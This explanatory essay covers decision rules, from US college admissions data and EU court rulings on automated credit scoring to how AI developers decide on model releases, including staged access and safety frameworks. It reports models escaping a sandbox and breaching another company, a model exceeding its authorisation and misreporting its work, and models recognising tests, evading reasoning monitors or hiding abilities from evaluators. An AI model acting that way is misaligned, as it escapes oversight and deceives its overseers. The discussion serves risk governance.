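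Massachusetts and 16 other states sued, and on 3 April 2026 a federal judge blocked the survey for public institutions in those states. He found that the department probably had the authority to collect the data but had adopted the survey arbitrarily, dropping its usual deliberations to meet a 120-day deadline (National Law Review's *Massachusetts Federal Court Halts ACTS Survey in Seventeen States*). On 24 April he extended the order to about 178 more institutions, but over 2,000 others still had to report (National Law Review's *ACTS Survey Blocked for Hundreds More Schools, but Thousands Still Must Comply*). The administration also sued Harvard for detailed admissions data, but a judge dismissed that case in early November (The College Fix's *Federal judge dismisses Trump administration lawsuit against Harvard demanding admissions data*, 2026).

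Colleges' duties in 2026 therefore depend on whether the injunction covers them. Even complete ACTS data could show only that a college admits one group more often than another at the same grades and test scores. They would leave the dispute between Arcidiacono and Card unresolved because they don't include essays, recommendations or readers' ratings. Garcia (2026), in *Washington Wants More Race Data From Colleges*, argues that much will depend on who interprets the numbers and for what purpose. The data may also be of poor quality at first. The Urban Institute's Bryan Cook told FedScoop that new federal collections have usually had a trial of at least a year, which ACTS did not.

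### When a score is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, national law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

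Many organisations buy their scores from someone else, which raises the question of who made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its clients, rather than SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

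The CJEU disagreed. The German judges had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is low. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would owe the borrower an explanation, since the agency could say that it had not made the decision and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The CJEU left the German court to establish whether the score had played that role in this case and, if so, whether an exception applied (MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*).

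Having a person sign off on a score therefore doesn't make the decision holistic if that person almost always follows the score. The judgment sets no percentage for how often a person must depart from the score. By the same reasoning, an automated test that rejects everyone who fails it would probably count as a decision about those people, even if staff carefully read the files of those who pass.

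### What an explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what the explanation should contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

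An expert appointed by an Austrian court wanted the agency that had scored a woman to disclose her data, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to her on each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check whether the agency had told her the truth.

The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied, however complex the calculation. Giving her a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is easy to work out for a weighted sum, as with applicant 3's two missing points. In a model where the effect of one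 factor depends on all the others, an accurate answer may hold only for small changes to that person's data.

The agency had also claimed trade secrecy. The CJEU ruled that a company making such a claim must show the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person assessed may see. It also ruled that Austria could not have a general rule denying access to trade secrets. The authority or court can therefore check whether the company's explanation is true, even if the person assessed never sees the formula.

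This gives the person a reason but doesn't measure error rates. An agency could explain every refusal truthfully and still refuse thousands of people who would have paid. These rights also apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation whose staff really weigh each file has no equivalent duty under these provisions, even though their judgement is harder to check than a formula.

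### Secret rules and secret questions

The best argument for secrecy is that it can prevent gaming. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when it does, using the case of an employer who wants effort on two tasks and a worker who privately knows which is easier. A worker who knows how much each task counts can concentrate on the easier one, but without that knowledge they risk concentrating on a task that counts for little.

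Suppose an applicant has ten hours to prepare, and each hour adds 1 point if spent on essays or 0.9 if spent on mathematics. If the university announces that it will add the two results, the applicant spends all ten hours on essays. If it announces instead that it will toss a coin afterwards and count only one subject, an applicant who has practised only essays gets either 10 points or 0, an average of 5. One who spends 4.7 hours on essays and 5.3 on mathematics gets about 4.7 points either way. An applicant who dislikes risk will probably give up the 0.3 points on average and study both subjects.

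Hiding the weights offers less protection when one task is much easier than the other. If an hour of mathematics added only 0.5 points, the safe result would fall to 3.3, and more applicants would gamble on essays. In the managerial example, a point gained by interview coaching costs a tenth as much as one gained by cramming for the ability test. Hiding the weights would achieve little, because applicants would buy the coaching unless they thought ability counted at least ten times as much as the interview. Ederer, Holden and Meyer also found that uncertainty has a drawback, because it exposes people to risk. Hiding the weights is most useful when the employer needs good work on both tasks and the worker only slightly prefers one.

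Their argument doesn't justify hiding the whole rule, because the applicant in the example knows about the coin toss and only its result is secret. When a university says nothing about its rule, applicants have to guess, and those who can pay a former admissions officer for advice guess better. This widens the differences in applicants' ability to game the rule, which make gaming harmful in Frankel and Kartik's model.

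A decider can instead publish the rule and keep the questions private until they are used. An examining body, for example, can announce the topics, weights and pass mark in advance and release the questions after the exam. If it also publishes a cryptographic hash of the question file beforehand (a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file), outsiders can later confirm that it didn't swap the questions. Because the questions become public, the body has to write new ones every time, which is extra work that many examiners already do.

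This works only for tests that the decider sets. A borrower's card balances or an applicant's school grades involve no questions that the decider could keep secret, so the decider has to give less weight to data that candidates can manipulate. It also fails if candidates can prepare for a type of question without acquiring the skill behind it. Some questions are too dangerous to release even after use, such as those that test whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon. The arrangement that the CJEU prescribed for trade secrets suits these better. An independent authority inspects the material in private, and the decider publishes the rule.

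## How AI developers decide whether to release a model

AI developers publish part of their release rules in *frontier safety frameworks*, which twelve companies have issued since a 2024 summit in Seoul. The frameworks describe the dangerous abilities each company tests for and the safeguards it promises if a model has them. They contain hurdles, but company staff judge whether a model has cleared them, so outsiders can seldom predict a decision from the text.

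### Five stages of access

A release is a series of decisions, most of which give more people access to the model.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Who decides | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | The team that trains it | Company leadership | Yes, by stopping |
| Internal use | Employees and the company's own AI agents | Company leadership | Yes, but not any harm already done |
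| Limited access | Chosen customers and outside testers | Company leadership, which also picks the users | Yes, with the same limit |
| General access | Anyone who signs up | Company leadership, usually on advice from safety staff | Yes, with the same limit |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters | Company leadership | No |

The developer makes the decision at every stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leaders accepted or rejected them, and a board committee oversaw the outcome. Anthropic's policy that year left the decision to its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Google DeepMind's framework assigned it to a corporate governance body.

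A model can cause serious harm well before it is generally available. CBS News reports that in the summer of 2026, two models OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has since acted at the training stage as well as at later ones. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards (Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

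Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can train away its safeguards. So before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that even this copy was below the threshold at which the company requires stronger safeguards.

### Thresholds that call for safeguards

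A developer may still release a model that crosses a capability threshold once stronger safeguards are in place. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe this as an if-then pair. If a measure of risk reaches one threshold, a measure of the safeguards must reach another, and if it can't, the developer should pause development or deployment. Only high capability combined with weak safeguards blocks a release.

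Under this structure, an error in either test can lead to the release of a dangerous model. Suppose that a model is above the capability threshold and its safeguards are too weak. In this invented example, the capability test wrongly places such a model below the threshold 30% of the time, the safeguard test wrongly passes it 20% of the time, and the errors are independent. The developer holds the model back only if both tests are right, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so 44% of such models are released. For these models, the rule works like Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, in which either of two reviewers can approve a project alone.

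A developer can close the first route by applying the stronger safeguards whenever it can't rule out that the model needs them. Only the safeguard test can then fail, and the share falls to 20%. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had established that the model had crossed the threshold. The drawback is that the safeguards will make models that didn't need them refuse some harmless requests.

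OpenAI's framework has two main levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. According to the system card for GPT-6.2, quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra reaches Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two areas. It is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches High for self-improvement.

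OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses separate headings for evaluations "used to assess" a threshold and "additional informational assessments". Some tests therefore seem to be used directly in assessing the threshold while others provide context, but the headings alone don't show what happens when their results conflict.

### Where judgement comes in

Even where the frameworks set hurdles, their wording leaves much to judgement. The table shows some of the operative words and the kind of rule each belongs to. The last two rows cover a medical test that OpenAI reports in its system cards and Anthropic's October 2025 report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work.

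| Part of the evidence or decision | Operative words or method | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at OpenAI | Must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Hurdle that people judge |
| Misuse safeguards at Anthropic, 2025 | "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the ability | Hurdle that people judge after trying to break the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's review before launch, 2025 | Risks "reduced to manageable levels" | Judgement |
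| HealthBench | Adds up points for criteria that physicians wrote and weighted | Composite |
| Anthropic's sabotage report | Risk "very low, but not completely negligible" | Judgement |

Composite scores mostly appear inside individual tests such as HealthBench. People then have to judge whether a set of these scores means a threshold has been reached, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Two careful reviewers could read the same results and disagree about whether a risk is "manageable", and a noise audit would show how often they do.

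The last judgement in the table rests on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that developers use:

- An *inability* argument claims that the model lacks the dangerous ability.
- A *control* argument claims that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability and tried to use it.
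- An *alignment* argument claims that the model is unlikely to try.

Unlike a committee's overall impression, a safety case makes its reasoning explicit, so a critic can challenge one premise and see what else depends on it. But it doesn't determine how much confidence is enough to release a model. If a control argument needs three independent premises and reviewers are 95% confident in each, they should be only 86% confident in the conclusion (0.95³), and someone still has to decide whether that is enough.

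A second argument can raise confidence if either would be sufficient by itself. Suppose reviewers are 80% confident in an inability argument and 90% confident in a control argument. The chance that at least one holds is 98% if they fail independently, but 90% if the control argument fails only when the inability argument does. A model that recognises tests could make both arguments fail together by hiding an ability from one set of evaluators and behaving well for the other.

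### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

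| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The findings on governance matter most for go/no-go decisions. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing serious steps like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and only three other companies scored above 0%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

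All twelve also scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. In terms of the cost ratio, a company that doesn't state this has not said how sure it must be before it releases a model. Several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its framework.

The grades measure what the documents promise, not what the companies do. A company with a vague framework may have strict internal rules, or the reverse. The benchmark is demanding and comes from an earlier proposal by a group that included Siméon Campos, one of the graders. Taking the best of twelve scores on each criterion probably inflates the 54% a little, because the best scores tend to include errors in the companies' favour, as with the winner's curse. The overall grade is also a composite, so a framework with no clear veto can make up the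 points elsewhere.

### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but kept the model's strongest cybersecurity functions for a restricted group. In a post that month, *Path to Astra*, it had described the model as its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

This decision fits the if-then rule. Crossing the threshold did not block the release, and OpenAI accepted general access to the rest of the model with limited access to the dangerous function as one of the safeguards. This approach lets a developer release a useful model despite one dangerous function, provided the developer can separate that function from the others. The separation fails if a user can get the public version to do what only the restricted group should be able to do.

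OpenAI also assessed much more than cybersecurity. About 50 pages of the system card for GPT-6 Astra cover alignment and how easily the model can be monitored. These pages include tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users about its coding and takes bait left for it during a difficult hacking problem. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, carried out some of the evaluations. Outsiders can see much of the evidence, but they cannot tell from the decision how bad any of these results would have had to be to stop the release.

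PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that in early November OpenAI allowed only vetted security teams to use its most capable cybersecurity model, because it considered general release too risky. Two weeks later it put GPT-6.2, which has comparable capabilities, on open sale. PYMNTS concludes that banks must assume attackers now have the same tools as defenders. That may overstate the change, because safeguards can keep the public from using everything a model is able to do. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals after finding that it had become easier to jailbreak, though Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, considers the problem only partly fixed.

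Each stage of a staged release is supposed to produce evidence for the next decision. Two weeks of use by vetted security teams could show whether the safeguards get in the way of legitimate work, but it could show much less about attackers, because the vetting excluded them.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra without treating two findings as vetoes, at least at the levels it observed. It reported in the system card that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

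### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

In the same month, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short on staying within scope and on reporting its work. Beaumont writes that OpenAI researchers had raised these concerns and that the company needed to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

Saachi Jain's statement about a trade-off fits a strict hurdle as well as it fits a compensatory rule that weighs persistence against staying within scope, because the trade-off could arise in training. Training a model to keep going when it meets an obstacle might also make it more likely to go around a restriction. The developer would then face a trade-off when building the model, even if its release rule were a strict hurdle on staying within scope.

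Three facts would distinguish these explanations: the model's score on staying within scope, the score OpenAI required, and whether OpenAI set that requirement before seeing the results. The public statements include none of them. The timing matters because a developer who sets the required score after seeing the results can always describe the decision as applying a standard.

The later release of GPT-6.2, which roughly matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, suggests that the bar may in practice be about the level of the last model OpenAI released. Such a relative standard is easy to apply because nobody has to state an acceptable level of risk, but it can become looser with each release. Suppose that a model exceeds its authorisation on 2% of tasks, and that the developer accepts any successor whose rate is at most a fifth higher. Five releases, each with a rate a fifth higher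 than the last, would raise it to about 5% (2% × 1.2⁵). Drug trials have the same problem, known as biocreep, when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the previous one.

Mowshowitz makes a related point about GPT-6.2. He expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge of making models safe to grow as models improve, so he takes similar scores to mean safety is not keeping up. Whether he is right depends on how much harm the model's errors can cause. The same 2% error rate is more dangerous in a model that has wider access and can break into other systems.

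### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. His reason, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), was that Anthropic's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". These programs check requests or answers and block those that look dangerous.

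The announcement covered several measures, and press reports mixed some of them up. CyberScoop links a six-week delay to the release of the latest model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and an Associated Press report carried by WPXI link the six weeks to the next model's pretraining, the first phase of training.

| Measure | Stage | Reason and length |
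|---|---|---|
| Pause in general release of new frontier models | General access | Until the misuse classifiers improve |
| Delay in full deployment of one model to staff | Internal use | While Anthropic tested it further and strengthened monitoring and controls |
| Start of pretraining moved from November to January | Continued training | At least six weeks, to improve security and alignment; no incident caused it |
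| Wait before using a new model to research more capable ones | Internal use | 14 days |

The pause in releases is the clearest example of a veto among the three decisions. The models were presumably better than their predecessors at many tasks, but this did not make up for weak classifiers. The required standard also rises with a model's ability, as in an if-then pair.

An example with invented numbers shows why it should. Suppose that a classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests, and that an attacker tries 100 different wordings whose chances of getting through are independent. The chance that at least one gets through is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the classifier catches 99.9%, the chance is 10%. If a new model makes each success ten times as harmful, the chance of success must fall to a tenth, or 6%, to keep the expected harm about the same. A classifier that was adequate for the old model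 may therefore be inadequate for the new one. But a stricter classifier usually blocks more legitimate requests, so the developer must also decide how many wrongly blocked requests it will accept.

Amodei's explanation, as CyberScoop quotes it, does not name the models, give the classifiers' error rates or state the required standard. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. The pause on newer models could still be real, but customers could continue to buy recent ones.

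Tech Trenches also asks how anyone outside Anthropic could confirm the delay in pretraining, since Anthropic alone knew the original date and will decide when its safety work is good enough. There is some evidence besides the announcement. Anthropic had told investors in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic has also given "employee-like access" to outside evaluators, including METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. These evaluators could confirm dates and check classifier results if their agreements allow them to publish what they find.

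Amodei calls the delays costly, and losing six weeks could matter because, by his account, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to the Associated Press, but the rise is poor evidence of how much the delays hurt the company because, as Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the shares that day.

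### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier models require developers to have and document a decision rule, but mostly leave its content to the developer.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria and a report on each model before they put it on the market. They also promise to go ahead with development, release or use only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. This is a legal hurdle, but each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The European Commission can ask for changes, restrict or recall a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

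California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use as well as release. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer who violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. It is hard to show that a developer has violated a framework that promises to act "as appropriate". The fine is also tiny for a company such as Anthropic, which Scripps News reports was worth around $1.3 trillion, so the law probably works more through publicity than penalties.

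New York came closer to adopting a legal test for release. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments that made the law much more like California's disclosure rules. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and proposes mandatory testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in every frontier company. According to the Associated Press, he would also block the training or deployment of models that reach capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Someone other than the developer could then enforce the if-then pairs in the companies' frameworks as a veto. A voluntary accord that several companies signed with President Trump in September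 recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators but creates no such veto.

### Thresholds on training compute

The laws use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as a simple test of which models they cover. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. California's threshold is 10²⁶, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

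A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens uses about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That puts it just above the European threshold and far below the Californian one.

Compute is a useful indicator because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and a model's behaviour in a test can't change it. It works as an easy first stage for identifying the models worth examining. But it is a poor measure of danger, because models trained with the same compute can differ in how safely they behave. When Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

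Progress in training methods also makes any fixed compute threshold less effective. Suppose an ability takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today and better methods halve the requirement every year. After two years, a developer could produce the same ability with 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, and any later model with that ability would fall below it.

### Limits based on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by a different number, one that measures how well they predict text. He proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would promise not to cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

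A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. *Log-perplexity*, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose that a text has four tokens and that the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Then

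log-perplexity = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.4) / 4 = 0.80,

and the perplexity is 2.24. The reciprocal, 0.45, is the geometric mean of the four probabilities. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower is better.

The Vanguard USA (2026) lists the main values OpenAI published. OpenAI measured them on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training. The last two columns convert the values, assuming natural logarithms.

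| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Geometric mean probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to resolve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki's reason for using this measure is that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction. A limit on prediction would apply however the developer improved it, including with AI that automates the research. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for such limits. A colleague preferred it to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

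The proposal concerns development, not release. Perplexity is measured on the base model, before the training that teaches it to follow instructions and respect restrictions. Two models built on the same base therefore have the same base perplexity, even if only one stays within its authorisation. A limit could stop a developer from building a more capable base model, but the developer would still need other evidence to decide whether to let anyone use a model below the limit.

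Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself, which Mint's *Explained* sets out.

**Developers use different test texts and training data.** Mowshowitz adds that they also divide text into tokens differently, and that OpenAI's own figures may not correct for a change it made to its method after GPT-4. If a new method divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well has a log-perplexity of 0.89 instead of 0.80, a larger difference than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, but not the differences in texts and training data. Microsoft's AI chief also objected that the companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

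Perplexity does not correspond to any particular task. Google DeepMind researchers say that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied to the post that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI can match abilities to scores after the fact, but a limit has to be set before anyone knows which abilities will appear past it.

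**Perplexity doesn't reflect progress after pretraining.** Training a model to reason in steps greatly increases its abilities but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have barely restrained OpenAI over that period, even though its models became much more capable. If perplexity is the only measure, this is the most damaging of the four weaknesses, which is why the words "and other measurements" matter so much.

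**Nobody knows the lowest achievable score.** Part of any text is unpredictable, so the score can't reach 0. If the lowest achievable score is 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.76 removes a fifth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.68 to 0.64 removes half of it. If the lowest is 0.30, the second step removes only about a tenth. The same gap between two limits could therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

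The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company took its measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set was small. A binding limit on perplexity would also give a developer close to it a reason to make its model look worse at prediction, whereas candidates usually try to look better than they are. The developer could report results on text that is harder to predict, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and put its effort into the later training that the measure doesn't capture.

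Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. His example of a milestone that would allow developers to exceed it was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The proposal thus has the same if-then form as the companies' frameworks, with perplexity as the measure of risk and monitoring as the safeguard. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal, but The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to it.

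## A layered release rule for AI systems, worked through

A limit on perplexity or training compute can tell a developer when to examine a model more closely, but not how much evidence of safety is enough to let people use it. A developer could settle this with a rule in three layers:

- A veto for each hazard. The developer lists the hazards that would make a model unacceptable, such as helping to build a biological weapon or acting outside its authorisation. The model must clear all of them, whatever its strengths.
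- A composite within each hazard. The developer adds up the graded evidence on that hazard to get the odds that the model is acceptable on it.
- Judgement for named exceptions. People may depart from the result only for reasons on a list drawn up beforehand, and they must explain themselves in writing.

The veto applies to the composite rather than to any single test, so one unlucky fail doesn't block a model's release. The numbers in the worked example below are invented to show how such a rule behaves and are not recommended values.

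Specialists have not agreed that a veto is right. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes it as unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Established risk management sometimes lets a company accept one risk if it has reduced others by at least as much. This is easiest to defend when the risks are of the same kind and fall on the same people. It is much harder to defend letting a model's good medical advice make up for its help with weapons.

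Risk can still add up across hazards when each has its own veto. If the odds that a model is acceptable are 500 to 1 on each of four independent hazards, the odds that it is acceptable on all four are only about 125 to 1. A developer who wants 500 to 1 overall needs about 2,000 to 1 on each. The example covers a single hazard.

### Higher odds for wider access

The required odds equal the cost ratio, which rises as more people can use the model and as mistakes become harder to undo.

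| Stage | Required odds that the model is fit | Largest acceptable chance that it is unfit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 5 to 1 | 17% |
| Limited access | 50 to 1 | 2% |
| General access | 500 to 1 | 0.2% |

Odds of 5 to 1 may be far too low for internal use of a model that can break into other companies' systems. An Anthropic spokesperson said in November that keeping a model inside the company does not ensure it is safe (刘, 2026, *模型太强而不敢发布”？*). The table has no row for published weights because evidence gathered with a developer's safeguards in place is of little use in judging copies whose users have removed those safeguards.

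Suppose the odds that a model is fit are 4 to 1 before testing, and the developer runs the three tests from the earlier examples. If the tests err independently, three passes raise the odds to 108 to 1, which is enough for limited access. If a fifth of unfit models have a defect that none of the tests can detect, three passes raise the odds to only 14.5 to 1, which is enough only for internal use.

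A developer who thinks the two cases equally likely should put the odds at about 25 to 1, which is still below the threshold for limited access. A cautious developer would use the lower figure, 14.5, to leave a safety margin. The EU's code of practice calls for such margins to allow for weak testing, safeguards that people bypass and models that improve after the assessment. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit these margins.

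The starting odds matter just as much. If they were 1 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, three passes would give odds of 27 to 1 with independent errors and 3.6 to 1 with the common cause. At 3.6 to 1, the model would not qualify even for internal use.

The same numbers show how strong a reason an exception needs. If the odds that a model is fit are 14.5 to 1, moving it into limited access requires a new fact that is about 3.5 times as likely to turn up for a fit model as for an unfit one. For general access, the fact must be about 35 times as likely. An acceptable reason might be that the model would replace a demonstrably worse one already in use. Exceptions that hold a model back can be easier to invoke, for instance when a reviewer finds the test questions in its training data.

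### What a quiet period adds

Each stage of a release can supply evidence for the next. A period is quiet if monitoring detects no serious incident during a fixed amount of use. Suppose that monitoring detects such an incident in 50% of periods for an unfit model and 2% for a fit one. A quiet period then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.50 = 1.96, so it nearly doubles the odds that the model is fit.

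| Quiet periods | Odds, independent errors | Odds, common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 108 (limited access) | 14.5 (internal use) |
| 1 | 212 | 28 |
| 2 | 415 | 56 (limited access) |
| 3 | 813 (general access) | 109 |
| 4 | | 214 |
| 5 | | 419 |
| 6 | | 822 (general access) |

If the errors are independent, the model goes straight to limited access and reaches general access after three quiet periods. If they share a common cause, it spends two periods in internal use and four in limited access.

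An incident is much stronger evidence than a quiet period. It is 25 times as likely with an unfit model as with a fit one (50% against 2%), so it divides the odds that the model is fit by 25. A model in general access at 813 to 1 would fall to about 33 to 1, return to internal use and need five more quiet periods to regain general access.

Periods should be defined by use rather than time. Suppose one period covers a million tasks. If only a tenth as many people use the model, the same length of time covers 100,000 tasks, and an unfit model has about a 7% chance of a visible incident instead of 50%. A quiet period then multiplies the odds by only 1.07, and it takes ten such periods to match one that covers a million tasks.

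Software companies already release products gradually because tests can't fully predict behaviour in use. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes shadow deployments, in which a company runs a new model on real requests and records its answers without showing them to users. A canary release then sends a small share of real traffic to the new model. Shadow deployment reveals less about an AI agent, because the agent's actions aren't carried out and it never receives their results.

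*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) combines gradual release with automatic triggers for withdrawing a model, such as an abnormal pattern of tool use. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) likewise recommends setting stopping criteria before a limited rollout begins. Without criteria set in advance, a developer can decide after an incident that it was too minor to count, and can therefore treat almost any period as free of incidents.

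The strength of evidence from a quiet period also depends on who the users are. In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, and Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" (McNeal 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). For misuse hazards, a quiet period among approved customers should count for much less than 1.96.

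### When monitoring misses what the tests missed

The calculation assumes that unfit models which pass the tests cause visible incidents as often as other unfit models do. That is doubtful when there is a common cause, because nearly all of the roughly 40 unfit models that pass all three tests have the hidden defect.

If monitoring also misses the defect, models with it have quiet periods as often as fit ones. The likelihood ratio of a quiet period is then 1, so the odds never rise above 14.6 to 1, however many quiet periods follow. The model can never qualify for limited access, but a developer who wrongly used the ratio of 1.96 would give it general access after six quiet periods.

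Partial overlap can also rule out release. General access requires that fewer than 3% of the models with the hidden defect also fool the monitoring, and limited access requires fewer than 29%. The developer therefore needs good evidence that the monitoring works differently from the tests. If both rely on a model's written reasoning, a model that has learned to keep its plans out of that reasoning can defeat both.

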